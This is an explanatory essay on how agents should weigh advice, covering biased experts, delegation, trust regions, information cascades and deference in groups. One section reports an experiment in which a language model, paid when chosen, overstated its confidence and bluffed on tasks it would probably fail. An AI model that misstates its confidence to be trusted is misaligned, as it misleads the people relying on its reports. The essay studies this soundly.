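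If the agent has no record of outcomes, the case for precise Bayesian weights is much weaker. It would have to guess its own accuracy, the adviser's accuracy and the correlation between their errors, and the road example shows how an overconfident guess about its own accuracy can reverse the ranking of two advisers. For numerical estimates, it can reasonably fall back on an equal average. If neither source tends to be too high or too low, the standard deviation of the average's error is never larger than that of the worse source, whatever the correlation. If the errors are independent, it is at most 71% as large. Two roads can't be averaged, so an agent that has no idea whether it or its adviser is better might as well choose at random when they disagree.

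It remains unclear how agents behave when they have good reason to think they predict worse than their advisers. Pescetelli and Yeung kept every participant's accuracy at about 71%, and Zhou and colleagues compared strong models with weak ones without telling any of them how often they were wrong. An experiment could give people or models an accurate record of their own errors but not of their advisers', then measure whether the weight they give advice moves closer to what the record justifies.

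## When the adviser wants something else

An agent may know exactly how often an adviser's private forecasts are right and still be misled, because the adviser may gain by reporting something different from what it believes. The second dispute is whether competence can make up for different aims. People routinely let doctors and financial advisers decide for them despite having different interests, which suggests that competence can. But different aims also give an adviser a reason to distort its advice, and the agent may then benefit little from what the adviser knows.

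### Advice from a biased expert

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of this problem in 1982. In their model, an expert knows a figure that the agent doesn't, can say anything without penalty, and wants the agent to act on a somewhat different one.

Suppose the agent is driving to dinner, and a delay on the road is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 minutes. The host knows how long the delay is. The agent wants to allow exactly that much extra time, and its loss is the square of its error. The host hates late guests, so he wants the agent to allow 6 minutes more than it needs. Measured in hours, the host's bias $b$ is 0.1.

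The host can't credibly report the exact delay. If the agent believed "20 minutes", the host would say it when the delay was 14. If the agent subtracted 6 minutes from every report, the host would add 12. Vaguer messages can still work. Suppose the host says "short" if the delay is below some point $a$ and "long" if it is above. The agent then allows $a/2$ or $(1+a)/2$, the middle of the range it has heard. When the delay is exactly $a$, the host must be indifferent between the two messages, so its preferred allowance, $a+b$, must lie halfway between the agent's two responses:

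$$a+b=\frac12\left(\frac a2+\frac{1+a}{2}\right)$$

With $b=0.1$, this gives $a=0.3$. "Short" therefore means less than 18 minutes, and the agent allows 9 minutes when the host says "short" and 39 when the host says "long". A host who knows the delay is 18 minutes wants the agent to allow 24, which is halfway between 9 and 39.

With more messages, the same condition makes each range longer than the one below it by $4b$, or 0.4. Three ranges would take up at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, more than the whole hour, so at most two messages can carry information. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two ranges don't fit, so the agent learns nothing from the adviser.

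The table compares four arrangements by average squared error, in squared hours.

| Arrangement | Agent's loss | Host's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides without advice | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Agent decides after hearing "short" or "long" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Host decides | 0.010 | 0 |
| Agent decides after an honest, exact report | 0 | 0.010 |

The host's bias also hurts the host, which would do better if it could commit to honesty. The agent does better by letting the host decide than by listening to its advice, because the host can pass on only a rough indication of what it knows. When the host decides, it uses everything it knows and adds only 6 minutes. In this example, letting the host decide is better than having no advice as long as the bias is below about 17 minutes.

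### Delegating every decision

In their study of delegation, Herrmann and colleagues separate three things that matter about an adviser: how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match the agent's, and its *reach*, meaning which decisions it can get access to. They first ask when an agent should be willing to hand over every possible decision. Total trust is enough if the agent and adviser share values, but the condition is much harder to meet if their values may differ.

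Let $u$ be the agent's utility function, and let $P$ and $V$ be the adviser's credences and utility function, which the agent may not know. The agent is willing to hand over every decision if and only if, for every $P$ and $V$ the adviser might have and every two acts $a$ and $b$,

$$E_\pi[u(a)\mid P,V]>E_\pi[u(b)\mid P,V]\quad\text{implies}\quad E_P[V(a)]>E_P[V(b)].$$

If the agent learned exactly what the adviser believes and wants, it would have to agree with the adviser's preferences between acts. Whenever the adviser considered one event more probable than another, the agent would also have to consider the first at least as probable as the second.

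To see why, suppose the agent would prefer $a$ after learning the adviser's beliefs and values, but the adviser would choose $b$. We can change both acts so that they have the same result whenever the adviser has different beliefs or values. The choice between the changed acts then matters only when the adviser chooses badly, so the agent expects to lose by letting the adviser choose. This argument requires that the set of available acts include these changed acts. The theorem also assumes that the adviser is certain of its own beliefs and values, which makes the condition on beliefs strict even when the agent and adviser have the same values.

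A slight difference in values is enough to violate the condition. Suppose both parties assign 1 to arriving on time and 0 to never arriving, but the agent assigns 0.6 to arriving late and the adviser assigns 0.7. A slow road always gets the agent there late. A fast road gets it there on time if open and not at all if closed, and both parties think it has a 65% chance of being open. The agent therefore prefers the fast road, but the adviser picks the slow one. Herrmann and colleagues conclude from such cases that delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment. However, the agent loses only 0.05 in expected value here, and the theorem does not distinguish this from a disastrous loss.

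### Delegating some decisions

An agent can disagree with an adviser much more than this and still delegate a limited set of decisions to it. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, the agent gives rain a 50% chance and will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains. The bet costs $x$, which the agent doesn't know in advance. The adviser's credence in rain will be either 0.6 or 0.4. The agent thinks the adviser is far too cautious, and that rain is certain if the adviser says 0.6 and impossible if it says 0.4.

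The agent can safely let this adviser decide whether to buy the bet, whatever its price. At a price of 0.5, the adviser buys only when it is going to rain, which is worth 0.25 to the agent, compared with 0 for deciding alone. At 0.9, the adviser never buys, and neither would the agent alone. The two would still disagree if the agent heard that the adviser's credence was 0.6, because the agent would then want to buy at 0.9. The agent would therefore lose by delegating if someone offered a bet at 0.9 that was void unless the adviser's credence was 0.6, but it doesn't expect to face such a bet.

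Both parties in this example want the same thing. To compare advisers with other values, Herrmann and colleagues score how much an agent expects to lose through mistakes. For a rule $D$ that accepts some gambles and rejects others, the expected loss is

$$L(D)=\sum_w \pi(w)\int_{\text{errors in }w}|g_w|\,d\mu(g),$$

where $g_w$ is what gamble $g$ pays the agent in world $w$, and $\mu$ gives the probabilities of facing different gambles. Accepting a gamble that loses 5 and rejecting one that would have won 5 count equally. If the agent and the adviser would face the same gambles, the agent should delegate when the adviser's rule has the lower expected loss.

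Their example is a box that holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal chance. Alice may open it and take the amount or leave it shut. Opening it is worth −$12.50 on average, so she leaves it. Bob learns one amount that is not in the box. He values money by its square root, so the four amounts are worth −20, 5, 10 and 15 to him, and he worries less than Alice about the large loss. If he learns that the box doesn't hold $25, he opens it, although Alice would not. The table gives Alice's average gain.

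| Who decides | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|
| Alice, without Bob's information | $0 |
| Someone with Bob's information and Alice's values | $29 |
| Bob | $23 |
| Bob, if he charges $50 | −$27 |

Bob's different values cost Alice about $6, but his information is worth $29, so she should let him decide if he does it for free. Her expected loss is $87.50 if she decides, because she misses every gain, and about $64.60 if he does.

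The options available to an adviser can matter as much as its information. In another example, Alice can choose from only three kinds of box, while Bob can also choose from two better kinds. He has the same beliefs and values as Alice, but his boxes are worth 1.90 on average, compared with 0.67 for hers. Herrmann and colleagues point out that delegating could benefit the agent even if the adviser were trying to harm it, as long as the adviser's worst option was better than the agent's best. But a wider range of options can also include much worse ones.

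When the two face different gambles, Herrmann and colleagues subtract the gains from good decisions from the expected loss and compare the results. This score can be misleading because it counts a missed gain as lost money. They add a $50 fee to the box example and conclude that Alice should still delegate, although she would be about $27 better off leaving every box shut. Comparing average gains avoids the problem.

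### Cutting back extreme advice

In these examples the agent has some idea of what the adviser wants. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) assumes the agent knows only the probability $\alpha$ that the adviser is honest. If the adviser is not honest, it may say anything, and the agent prepares for the worst case, in which the adviser is trying to do as much harm as possible.

They prove that any best policy for the agent amounts to choosing a *trust region*, a set of credences it will accept. If the adviser reports a credence inside the region, the agent takes it at face value and combines it with its own information. If the report is outside, the agent acts as if the adviser had reported a credence on the edge of the region. When there are only two possible states, such as the left road being open or the right road being open, the region is an interval around the prior. For example,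 an agent with a region from 24% to 76% treats a report of 95% as 76%.

An enemy gains most from extreme reports, because those would move the agent furthest. In the worst case, only honest advisers make moderate reports, so the agent can believe those reports. Honest advisers and enemies both make extreme reports, in proportions such that the correct credence after hearing one is at the edge of the region. The agent is therefore doing ordinary Bayesian updating, on the assumption that it faces the most harmful adviser it might encounter.

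Three things determine the region's size and position:

- *The probability of honesty.* With two states, the region shrinks to the prior if $\alpha$ is one half or less. If every bit of information is useful to the agent, the region grows steadily above that and covers everything at $\alpha=1$.
- *The spread of an honest adviser's credences.* If honest advisers are rarely near certainty, a near-certain report is more likely to come from an enemy.
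- *The decision.* The region shifts towards credences at which a small change in information makes less difference to the agent's action.

One of Dworczak and Smolin's examples gives an exact answer. Suppose the agent starts at 50%, has no information of its own and wants the best Brier score, and an honest adviser's credence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The edges of the region are then at $0.5\pm r$, where

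$$r=\frac{1-\sqrt{1+\alpha-2\alpha^2}}{2\alpha}.$$

The table compares worst-case scores. An agent that ignores the adviser scores 0.25, and lower is better.

| Probability of honesty | Trust region | Score if the agent believes every report | Score with the trust region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% only | 0.458 | 0.250 |
| 60% | 45% to 55% | 0.400 | 0.247 |
| 75% | 36% to 64% | 0.313 | 0.233 |
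| 90% | 24% to 76% | 0.225 | 0.203 |
| 99% | 8% to 92% | 0.173 | 0.172 |

At 75%, believing every report is worse than ignoring the adviser, but cutting back the extreme ones still helps a little. Dworczak and Smolin suggest using the method for software that reads medical scans. A doctor would use moderate probabilities of cancer as reported, but a near-certain result would need support from further tests or another reader.

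If the agent can only accept or reject an option and has no information of its own, the best policy is almost always to trust the adviser completely or not at all. Suppose a ticket costs 0.70 and pays 1 if the north road is open, and honest credences are again spread evenly. The agent should follow the adviser's recommendation only if the probability that the adviser is honest is above about 84%. For choices of this kind, the threshold is never below one half.

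With more possible states and actions, an adviser can be useful even if it is probably dishonest. Suppose exactly one of ten roads is open and the adviser knows which. If there is only a 20% chance that the adviser is honest, the road it names has at least a 20% chance of being open, compared with 10% for a road picked at random.

The worst-case assumption makes the agent too cautious about advisers who are merely biased. The dinner host, for example, exaggerates by a few minutes but isn't trying to make the agent's trip as bad as possible. The agent also has to know $\alpha$, which a track record on small matters may not show.

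### Advisers who misstate their confidence

An adviser who wants more work may exaggerate how sure it is. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an adviser who earns a fee whenever the agent delegates a task to it. The agent can instead do the task itself, which costs more but always succeeds. The adviser privately knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. It may be honest or strategic, and more or less able. If the agent does the task itself, it doesn't find out whether the adviser would have succeeded.

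In the experiments described below, the adviser succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, and delegating is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least 60%. If half of all tasks are easy and strategic advisers always claim high confidence, the agent should delegate after a report of high confidence only if it already thought the adviser had at least a 44% chance of being honest.

Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic advisers won't report honestly in either round of a two-round game. In the last round, they have no future reputation to protect. In the first round, if the agent expected every report to be honest, it would attribute any failure after a high report to bad luck. An adviser could then bluff about a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

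Concern for the future can reduce bluffing, but nothing in the game fully restores honest reports. Suppose the agent would stop trusting the adviser after one failure. Bluffing about a hard task then earns today's fee but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. An adviser that values today's fee at more than 85% of the next one always bluffs, and a more patient one bluffs only some of the time. If the agent would still trust the adviser after a failure, the adviser always bluffs, however patient it is, so the agent may get less honest reports from an adviser it trusts more.

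Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the adviser's role and told it the true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail and on 98% of the easy ones. Where the theory predicts that an adviser will always bluff, the model bluffed about 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the agent would delegate. Because of this bluffing, an agent that believed the reports lost 68% of the benefit it could have got from an honest adviser. Of that loss, 71% was information that the agent couldn't have recovered even if it had known exactly how often the model bluffed.

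The same distortion appeared when the model answered real multiple-choice maths questions and estimated its own chance of being right. Its average confidence was 0.285 higher for right answers than for wrong ones when the researchers simply asked, but only 0.139 higher in the game. This is evidence that an incentive to be chosen can make a model's reports less informative, but it doesn't show how often models behave this way when nobody has set up such an incentive.

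### How people guard against interested testimony

To allow for an adviser's motives, the agent has to reason about why the adviser spoke. In *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) model a speaker who chooses what to say by putting weight $\lambda$ on the listener's reward and $1-\lambda$ on the speaker's own. The listener uses Bayes' theorem to infer an action's value from the statement. If the speaker is purely selfish, the statement does not change the listener's belief.

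A recommendation is weaker evidence when the adviser has a known interest in making it. Suppose a credit card is equally likely to be good or bad for the listener. A caring friend recommends it only if it is good, while a selfish one who earns a bonus recommends it either way. If the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the friend is caring, the recommendation raises the probability that the card is good from 50% to 67%. If the listener puts that chance at 90%, the probability rises to 91%. The listener learns something in both cases, so a policy of never believing anyone who could profit from lying would discard useful advice.

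Oktar and colleagues asked 77 people to imagine that someone had recommended a credit card. The recommender was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and earned a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated the card lower when the bonus was larger, and higher when they thought the recommender cared more about them. As the model predicts, the bonus mattered less when the recommender was closer to them, although this effect was small. A stranger's recommendation could push the rating below neutral, so people sometimes treated it as evidence against the card.

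People therefore adjust for motives they know about. But the participants only imagined the recommendations, and they saw all the bonuses side by side, which made the comparison obvious. The researchers didn't test whether people notice an interest that nobody has pointed out, and they haven't yet fitted their model to the ratings.

### Which rules fail first

Reflection is the first rule to fail when interests diverge, at least if the agent applies it to the adviser's reports. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the agent cannot believe exact reports from an adviser with any bias. Total trust has a similar problem, because it concerns the adviser's beliefs, and the agent now hears only what the adviser chooses to report. Handing over every decision also loses its guarantee if their values differ at all, although the resulting loss may be small.

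Bayesian updating still works if the agent's likelihoods take the adviser's motives into account. Suppose the adviser on the roads is right 80% of the time, but there is a 30% chance that it profits from trips north and says "north" every day. The likelihood ratio for "north" falls from 4 to

$$\frac{0.7\times0.8+0.3}{0.7\times0.2+0.3}\approx1.95,$$

while "south" still has a ratio of 4 in favour of south. Advice against the adviser's possible interest therefore keeps its full weight. An agent whose own forecast is south should still go north after hearing "north", unless the chance that the adviser is selling trips is above about 71%.

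Limited delegation and trust regions remain useful longest as the adviser's aims diverge from the agent's, because both can allow for the difference. Limited delegation requires a reasonable estimate of what the adviser will do in the decisions that are likely to come up, while a trust region requires only the probability that the adviser is honest and the spread of honest credences. So an adviser's competence can make up for different aims on a limited set of decisions, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in general.

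A report that changes with what the adviser stands to gain, while the facts stay the same, is evidence of bias. Errors that always point the same way are weaker evidence, because an old map could also make an honest forecaster favour the north road. In Arghal and colleagues' maths test, the model's average confidence was 0.096 above its accuracy when it had nothing to gain, and 0.192 above it in the game. The initial 0.096 looks like a mistake, and the increase is evidence of bias.

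An adviser that expects this comparison can exaggerate equally in both settings so that it seems merely mistaken. The agent can then use the adviser's record to correct its reports, as it would for any badly calibrated forecaster, and watch whether the adviser starts to exaggerate more. The correction gives a biased adviser a reason to do so, but gives a mistaken one no reason to change its reports.

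## When many agents defer to one another

The third dispute is whether a rule for weighting guidance that is right for one agent stays right when every agent follows it. An honest and competent adviser may add no new information because it is only repeating what someone else said. An agent can adjust for an adviser that happens to share its sources, but when every agent defers, the deference creates shared errors.

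### How a cascade forms

In an *information cascade*, successive agents copy earlier choices and ignore their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that even rational agents will start one.

In their model, applied to the roads, drivers reach the fork one at a time. Each has a private forecast that is right 55% of the time, independently of the others. Each sees which way all the earlier drivers turned, but not what they forecast or whether they arrived. A driver who thinks both roads are equally likely to be open tosses a coin.

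1. The first driver follows her own forecast. Suppose she turns north.
2. The second driver can tell that she forecast north. If he also forecast north, he goes north. If he forecast south, the two forecasts cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If both went north, the third driver knows that the first forecast north and that the second probably did. Even if her own forecast is south, the north road has a 51.7% chance of being open, so she goes north whatever her forecast.
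4. The fourth driver knows that the third would have gone north anyway, so he learns nothing from her turn. He is in the same position as she was and also goes north, as does everyone after him.

If the first two drivers turn different ways, their forecasts must have differed. These cancel out, and the third driver starts afresh.

Now suppose the north road is the open one. The first two drivers both go north with probability 0.55 × (0.55 + 0.45/2) = 0.426, and both go south with probability 0.45 × (0.45 + 0.55/2) = 0.326. Otherwise the next two drivers repeat the process. The chance that the line settles on the closed road is therefore 0.326/(0.326 + 0.426), or 43.4%. For forecasts that are right with probability $p$, it is

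$$\frac{(2-p)(1-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}.$$

The table compares this with the error rates of a driver who ignores everyone else and of a majority vote among 101 drivers who forecast independently.

| Error rate of one driver alone | Error rate late in the line | Error rate of a majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43.4% | 16% |
| 35% | 30.6% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 19.2% | below 0.001% |
| 10% | 6.0% | below 0.001% |

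Drivers with poor forecasts have the most to gain from one another, but they gain very little by watching each other's choices. Waiting until more drivers have chosen doesn't help, because the chance that a cascade has started after ten drivers is above 99.9%.

An onlooker who sees the first thousand cars all turn north should be only 56.6% sure that the north road is open, the same as after the first two. Someone who counted every car as an independent forecast would be 88% sure after ten cars and 98% sure after twenty.

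Putting the best forecaster first can make things worse. If the first driver is right 56% of the time and the others 55%, everyone copies the first driver and is right 56% of the time. If the first driver is right only 54% of the time, the second driver follows his own forecast. This gives later drivers more information, and those far back in the line are right 58% of the time. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the later research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) mention that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted from least to most senior, which limits this effect.

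Bikhchandani and his co-authors assume two options and finitely many possible private signals when they prove that a cascade almost surely starts. In more general settings, learning may become very slow instead of stopping.

Real behaviour often resembles a cascade. The survey describes patients who refused good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. It also describes an experiment in which the same songs ended up with very different popularity rankings in several separate online music markets. Both cases show large groups following a few early choices, but neither is conclusive, since people may also enjoy a song more because it is popular.

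### Sharing what choices hide

The cascade starts because a driver's turn reveals so little about her forecast. The third driver goes north with a credence of 61.5% if her own forecast is north and 51.7% if it is south, so the drivers behind her can't tell from her turn which forecast she had. If she stated her credence, they could work it out. If every driver did this, the 101st would have 101 forecasts to use and would be right 84% of the time.

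Sharing information publicly, even occasionally, makes a correct cascade more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate the effect of public announcements when private signals are right 75% of the time and each announcement is as informative as one private signal. With no announcements, the line ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one announcement per thousand people, and to 98% with ten. A few announcements can have such a large effect because a cascade rests on only about two people's information, however many have joined it.

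A driver can supply an announcement of this kind by following the crowd and saying what she would have done alone. Acting on her own forecast instead would slightly lower her chance of arriving. Drivers can also help without speaking. If those who are exactly undecided followed their own forecasts instead of tossing a coin, they would lose nothing, and drivers late in the line would be right 59.9% of the time instead of 56.6%. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* notes that, for the same reason, a slightly overconfident driver can improve the decisions of the drivers behind her.

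### Rogers' paradox

Copying can also reduce how much information a group collects. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers described a model in which copying benefits the individual but leaves the population no better off, a result now known as *Rogers' paradox*.

Suppose that whichever road is open today will be closed tomorrow with probability 0.1, and the other will then open. Some drivers check the junction first. They always take the open road, but checking costs 0.2, where arriving is worth 1. The rest copy a random driver from the day before, at no cost. If a share $q$ of drivers copy, a copier's chance $A$ of arriving satisfies

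$$A=0.1+0.8\,(1-q+qA),$$

because the expression in brackets is the chance that the copied driver was on the open road yesterday. The table gives the resulting payoffs.

| Share who copy | Copier's payoff | Checker's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.875 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 62.5% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Everyone | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |

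Copying works better than checking until 62.5% of drivers copy. If drivers keep switching to whichever works better, they end up at that share, and each does exactly as well as they would if nobody could copy.

The rule *copy when uncertain* can avoid the paradox. Suppose that on any given day checking lowers the payoff by 0.05 for half of the drivers and by 0.35 for the other half, who have a poor view of the junction, so the average reduction is still 0.2. If the first half check and the second half copy, the average payoff rises to 0.89, and no driver can gain by doing otherwise. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* describes a similar shift in the research, from early work that treated copying as "parasitic" to later models in which it can benefit both individuals and populations.

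People seem to follow this rule to some extent. Bikhchandani and his co-authors cite a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard in which people were more open to influence the less sure they were of their own judgement.

But the rule works only if some agents are confident while others are uncertain. If fog makes checking hard for everyone and they all copy one another for ten days, the share of agents on the open road falls from 100% before the fog to 55% on the tenth day. Agents who all distrust their own predictions face a similar problem, because each has a good reason to copy and nobody adds new information.

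### The social learning tournament

A computer tournament reported in *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell et al., 2010) gave a much more favourable picture of copying. The organisers offered €10,000 for the strategy that best combined copying with trial and error, and received 104 entries.

Each simulated agent could choose among 100 behaviours. Most had low payoffs and a few had high ones, and the payoffs changed from time to time. In each round, an agent made one of three moves:

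- *Innovate* showed it the exact payoff of a random behaviour it didn't yet know.
- *Observe* showed it, with some error, what one or more other agents were doing and how well it paid.
- *Exploit* used a behaviour it already knew, and was the only move that earned anything.

Agents had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round, and more successful agents had more offspring, who usually inherited their strategy. The entries first competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed together under a range of conditions. A strategy's score was its average share of the population in the last quarter of each simulation.

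The most successful strategies hardly ever innovated, even though observing took just as long and was less accurate. They spent little time learning, and did so mainly when payoffs fell. The winner, *discountmachine*, learned almost entirely by observing and gave less weight to older information.

Copying worked so well because agents usually used the best behaviour they knew, so observers saw behaviours that had already been filtered. For example, if the average payoff of a random behaviour is 1, the best of three random behaviours has an average payoff of 1.83 under the tournament's distribution of payoffs.

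The tournament doesn't refute the cascade model, because its agents could see how well a behaviour worked, whereas the drivers at the fork never learn whether those ahead of them arrived. It also doesn't refute Rogers' paradox, because a strategy won by taking over the population, which it can do without making the population better off. Agents also sometimes miscopied the behaviour they observed, which could introduce new behaviours even when nobody innovated.

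Later studies of people suggest that visible results matter. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (2018) finds that entrants mostly copied the current leader's code, and at least half the lines were new in only 3.8% of entries. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (2020) reports that in an online quiz with 225 participants, those who copied more scored higher when they could see others' success or prestige. The evidence for this link was weaker when they couldn't, but the estimates overlap enough that the difference could be due to chance. Most participants rarely copied, and 68 never did.

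When people can see others' results, they also have a reason to let others do the exploring. According to *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (2026), economic models predict that groups will then explore less than would be best for them. Several experiments have found less exploration in groups, but the overall evidence is mixed. The reluctance to copy seen in the quiz may partly protect groups from exploring too little, though the individuals do somewhat worse.

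### Deferring without hiding it

People who defer in conversation face many of the same problems. In *Dangers of deference*, Benson-Tilsen (2022) warns that a group whose members defer to one another will count the same evidence several times, hold correlated beliefs and leave many possibilities unexplored. He adds that people who expect to defer anyway have less reason to look for new information, much like the copiers in Rogers' model.

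He also raises concerns that these models don't cover. Someone who adopts another person's opinion without the reasons behind it can't update it properly. A driver who goes north only because others did can't tell whether news of a flooded river should change her mind. People who copy a belief may also have inferred it wrongly from the other person's behaviour. And if people defer to whoever already has the most followers, those who become popular early will gain still more followers.

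His later essay *The problem of graceful deference* (2025) gives an example from the community working to reduce existential risk from AI. Benson-Tilsen considers Eliezer Yudkowsky its best strategic thinker, but believes deference to him led the community to invest too much in technical research and too little in persuading people not to build artificial general intelligence. He thinks people could have reduced the harm by saying "I think X, mainly because Yudkowsky thinks X". Others could then have examined one person's argument instead of facing an apparent consensus.

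Wei Dai objected in the comments that people planning a career on this problem could have first become experts in its strategy and formed their own judgements. Benson-Tilsen answered that each of the questions could take a career and that a newcomer can't master them all. Dai's point is a good reason to stop deferring on the questions one works on for years, but it doesn't help with the others.

*Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) therefore tries to make deference less harmful without ending it. Among Benson-Tilsen's suggestions are these:

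- Keep your own view apart from the one you have adopted. If you change your probability because of what others think, also report what it was before.
- Say where you got a claim, so that listeners don't count one source twice and can discard the claim if the source turns out to be bad.
- Say what would make you stop deferring to someone, such as visible errors in their main argument.
- Give the other person "stewardship, not authority" over your judgements, which means keeping track of how well they do and being ready to withdraw your trust.

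The first suggestion addresses the problem at the fork. A driver who says "I'm going north because the others did, but my own forecast was south" gives later drivers the information that the turn alone would have hidden. Benson-Tilsen doesn't test how well these habits work among people, who may be embarrassed to admit that they are deferring or may not notice it.

### The case for deference

Nobody can investigate every question they have to act on, as Benson-Tilsen also argues, so a group whose members never deferred to one another would waste most of what they know. The practical issue is whether people tend to defer to those who know most. *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* (Douven and Kriegeskorte, 2026) shows that this can happen even if nobody starts with a reputation or keeps track records.

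One simulation used probability judgements from 376 people on 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true, with one agent representing each person. Every agent has an urn that starts with one ball for each agent, including itself. In each round, it picks a random claim, draws a ball and looks up the judgement of the agent that ball represents. When the truth is revealed, it compares that agent's Brier score with its own. If the other agent did better, it adds another ball for that agent, and otherwise it adds one for itself. Agents who give good answers therefore become more likely to be consulted again.

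In a typical run of 1,000 rounds, the correlation between how often agents were consulted and how many claims they classified correctly rose to about 0.81. When the agents pooled their urns, they identified the best judges faster and more accurately. The rule is very simple, and *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025) argues that simple reward learning also explains important parts of how people choose whom to copy.

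The simulation is less informative about how much agents gain. Douven and Kriegeskorte compare each agent's own scores with its "achieved" scores, which take the better of its own score and the consulted agent's on each claim. Real agents have to choose between the two before they know the truth. Even random consultation would look beneficial by this measure, because it can never make the score worse.

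The model also leaves out the conditions that produce cascades, because agents learn the truth after every round and always report their own judgement rather than a borrowed one. It therefore supports deference among agents who get feedback and keep their own views separate. A community that lacks both could just as easily concentrate its trust on whoever spoke first.

### What to add to the weights

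An agent whose advisers also defer to one another should count the separate forecasts behind their advice, not the number of advisers. Suppose the agent forecasts "south", and its forecasts are right 55% of the time. Five advisers, whose private forecasts are independent and each right 60% of the time, all say "north". The table shows how much the agent's credence depends on how the advisers reached that answer.

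| How the advisers reached their answer | Agent's credence in north |
|---|---|
| Each forecast alone | 86% |
| Each saw the earlier choices, as at the fork | 58% |
| Four repeated the first without forecasting | 55% |
| The first forecast north, the other four privately forecast south but followed | 20% |

The second and fourth rows can describe the same five advisers. The agent would go north if it knew only their choices and the order in which they made them, but south if it asked each adviser what they had thought before hearing the others. Their answers can be more useful than several further recommendations.

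If the agent can't ask, it should find out whether the advisers could see one another's choices and whether they also saw the results. Agreement among people who saw only each other's choices should count for little more than the first one or two opinions. If they also saw the results, their agreement should count for more, as long as conditions haven't changed since. The agent should be just as careful with track records, because an adviser who copies a good forecaster can build up an excellent record and then become useless when that forecaster leaves.

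Even when the agent is right to follow its advisers, it should say what its own forecast was and whose advice it took. Otherwise the next driver may count its turn north as another independent forecast.
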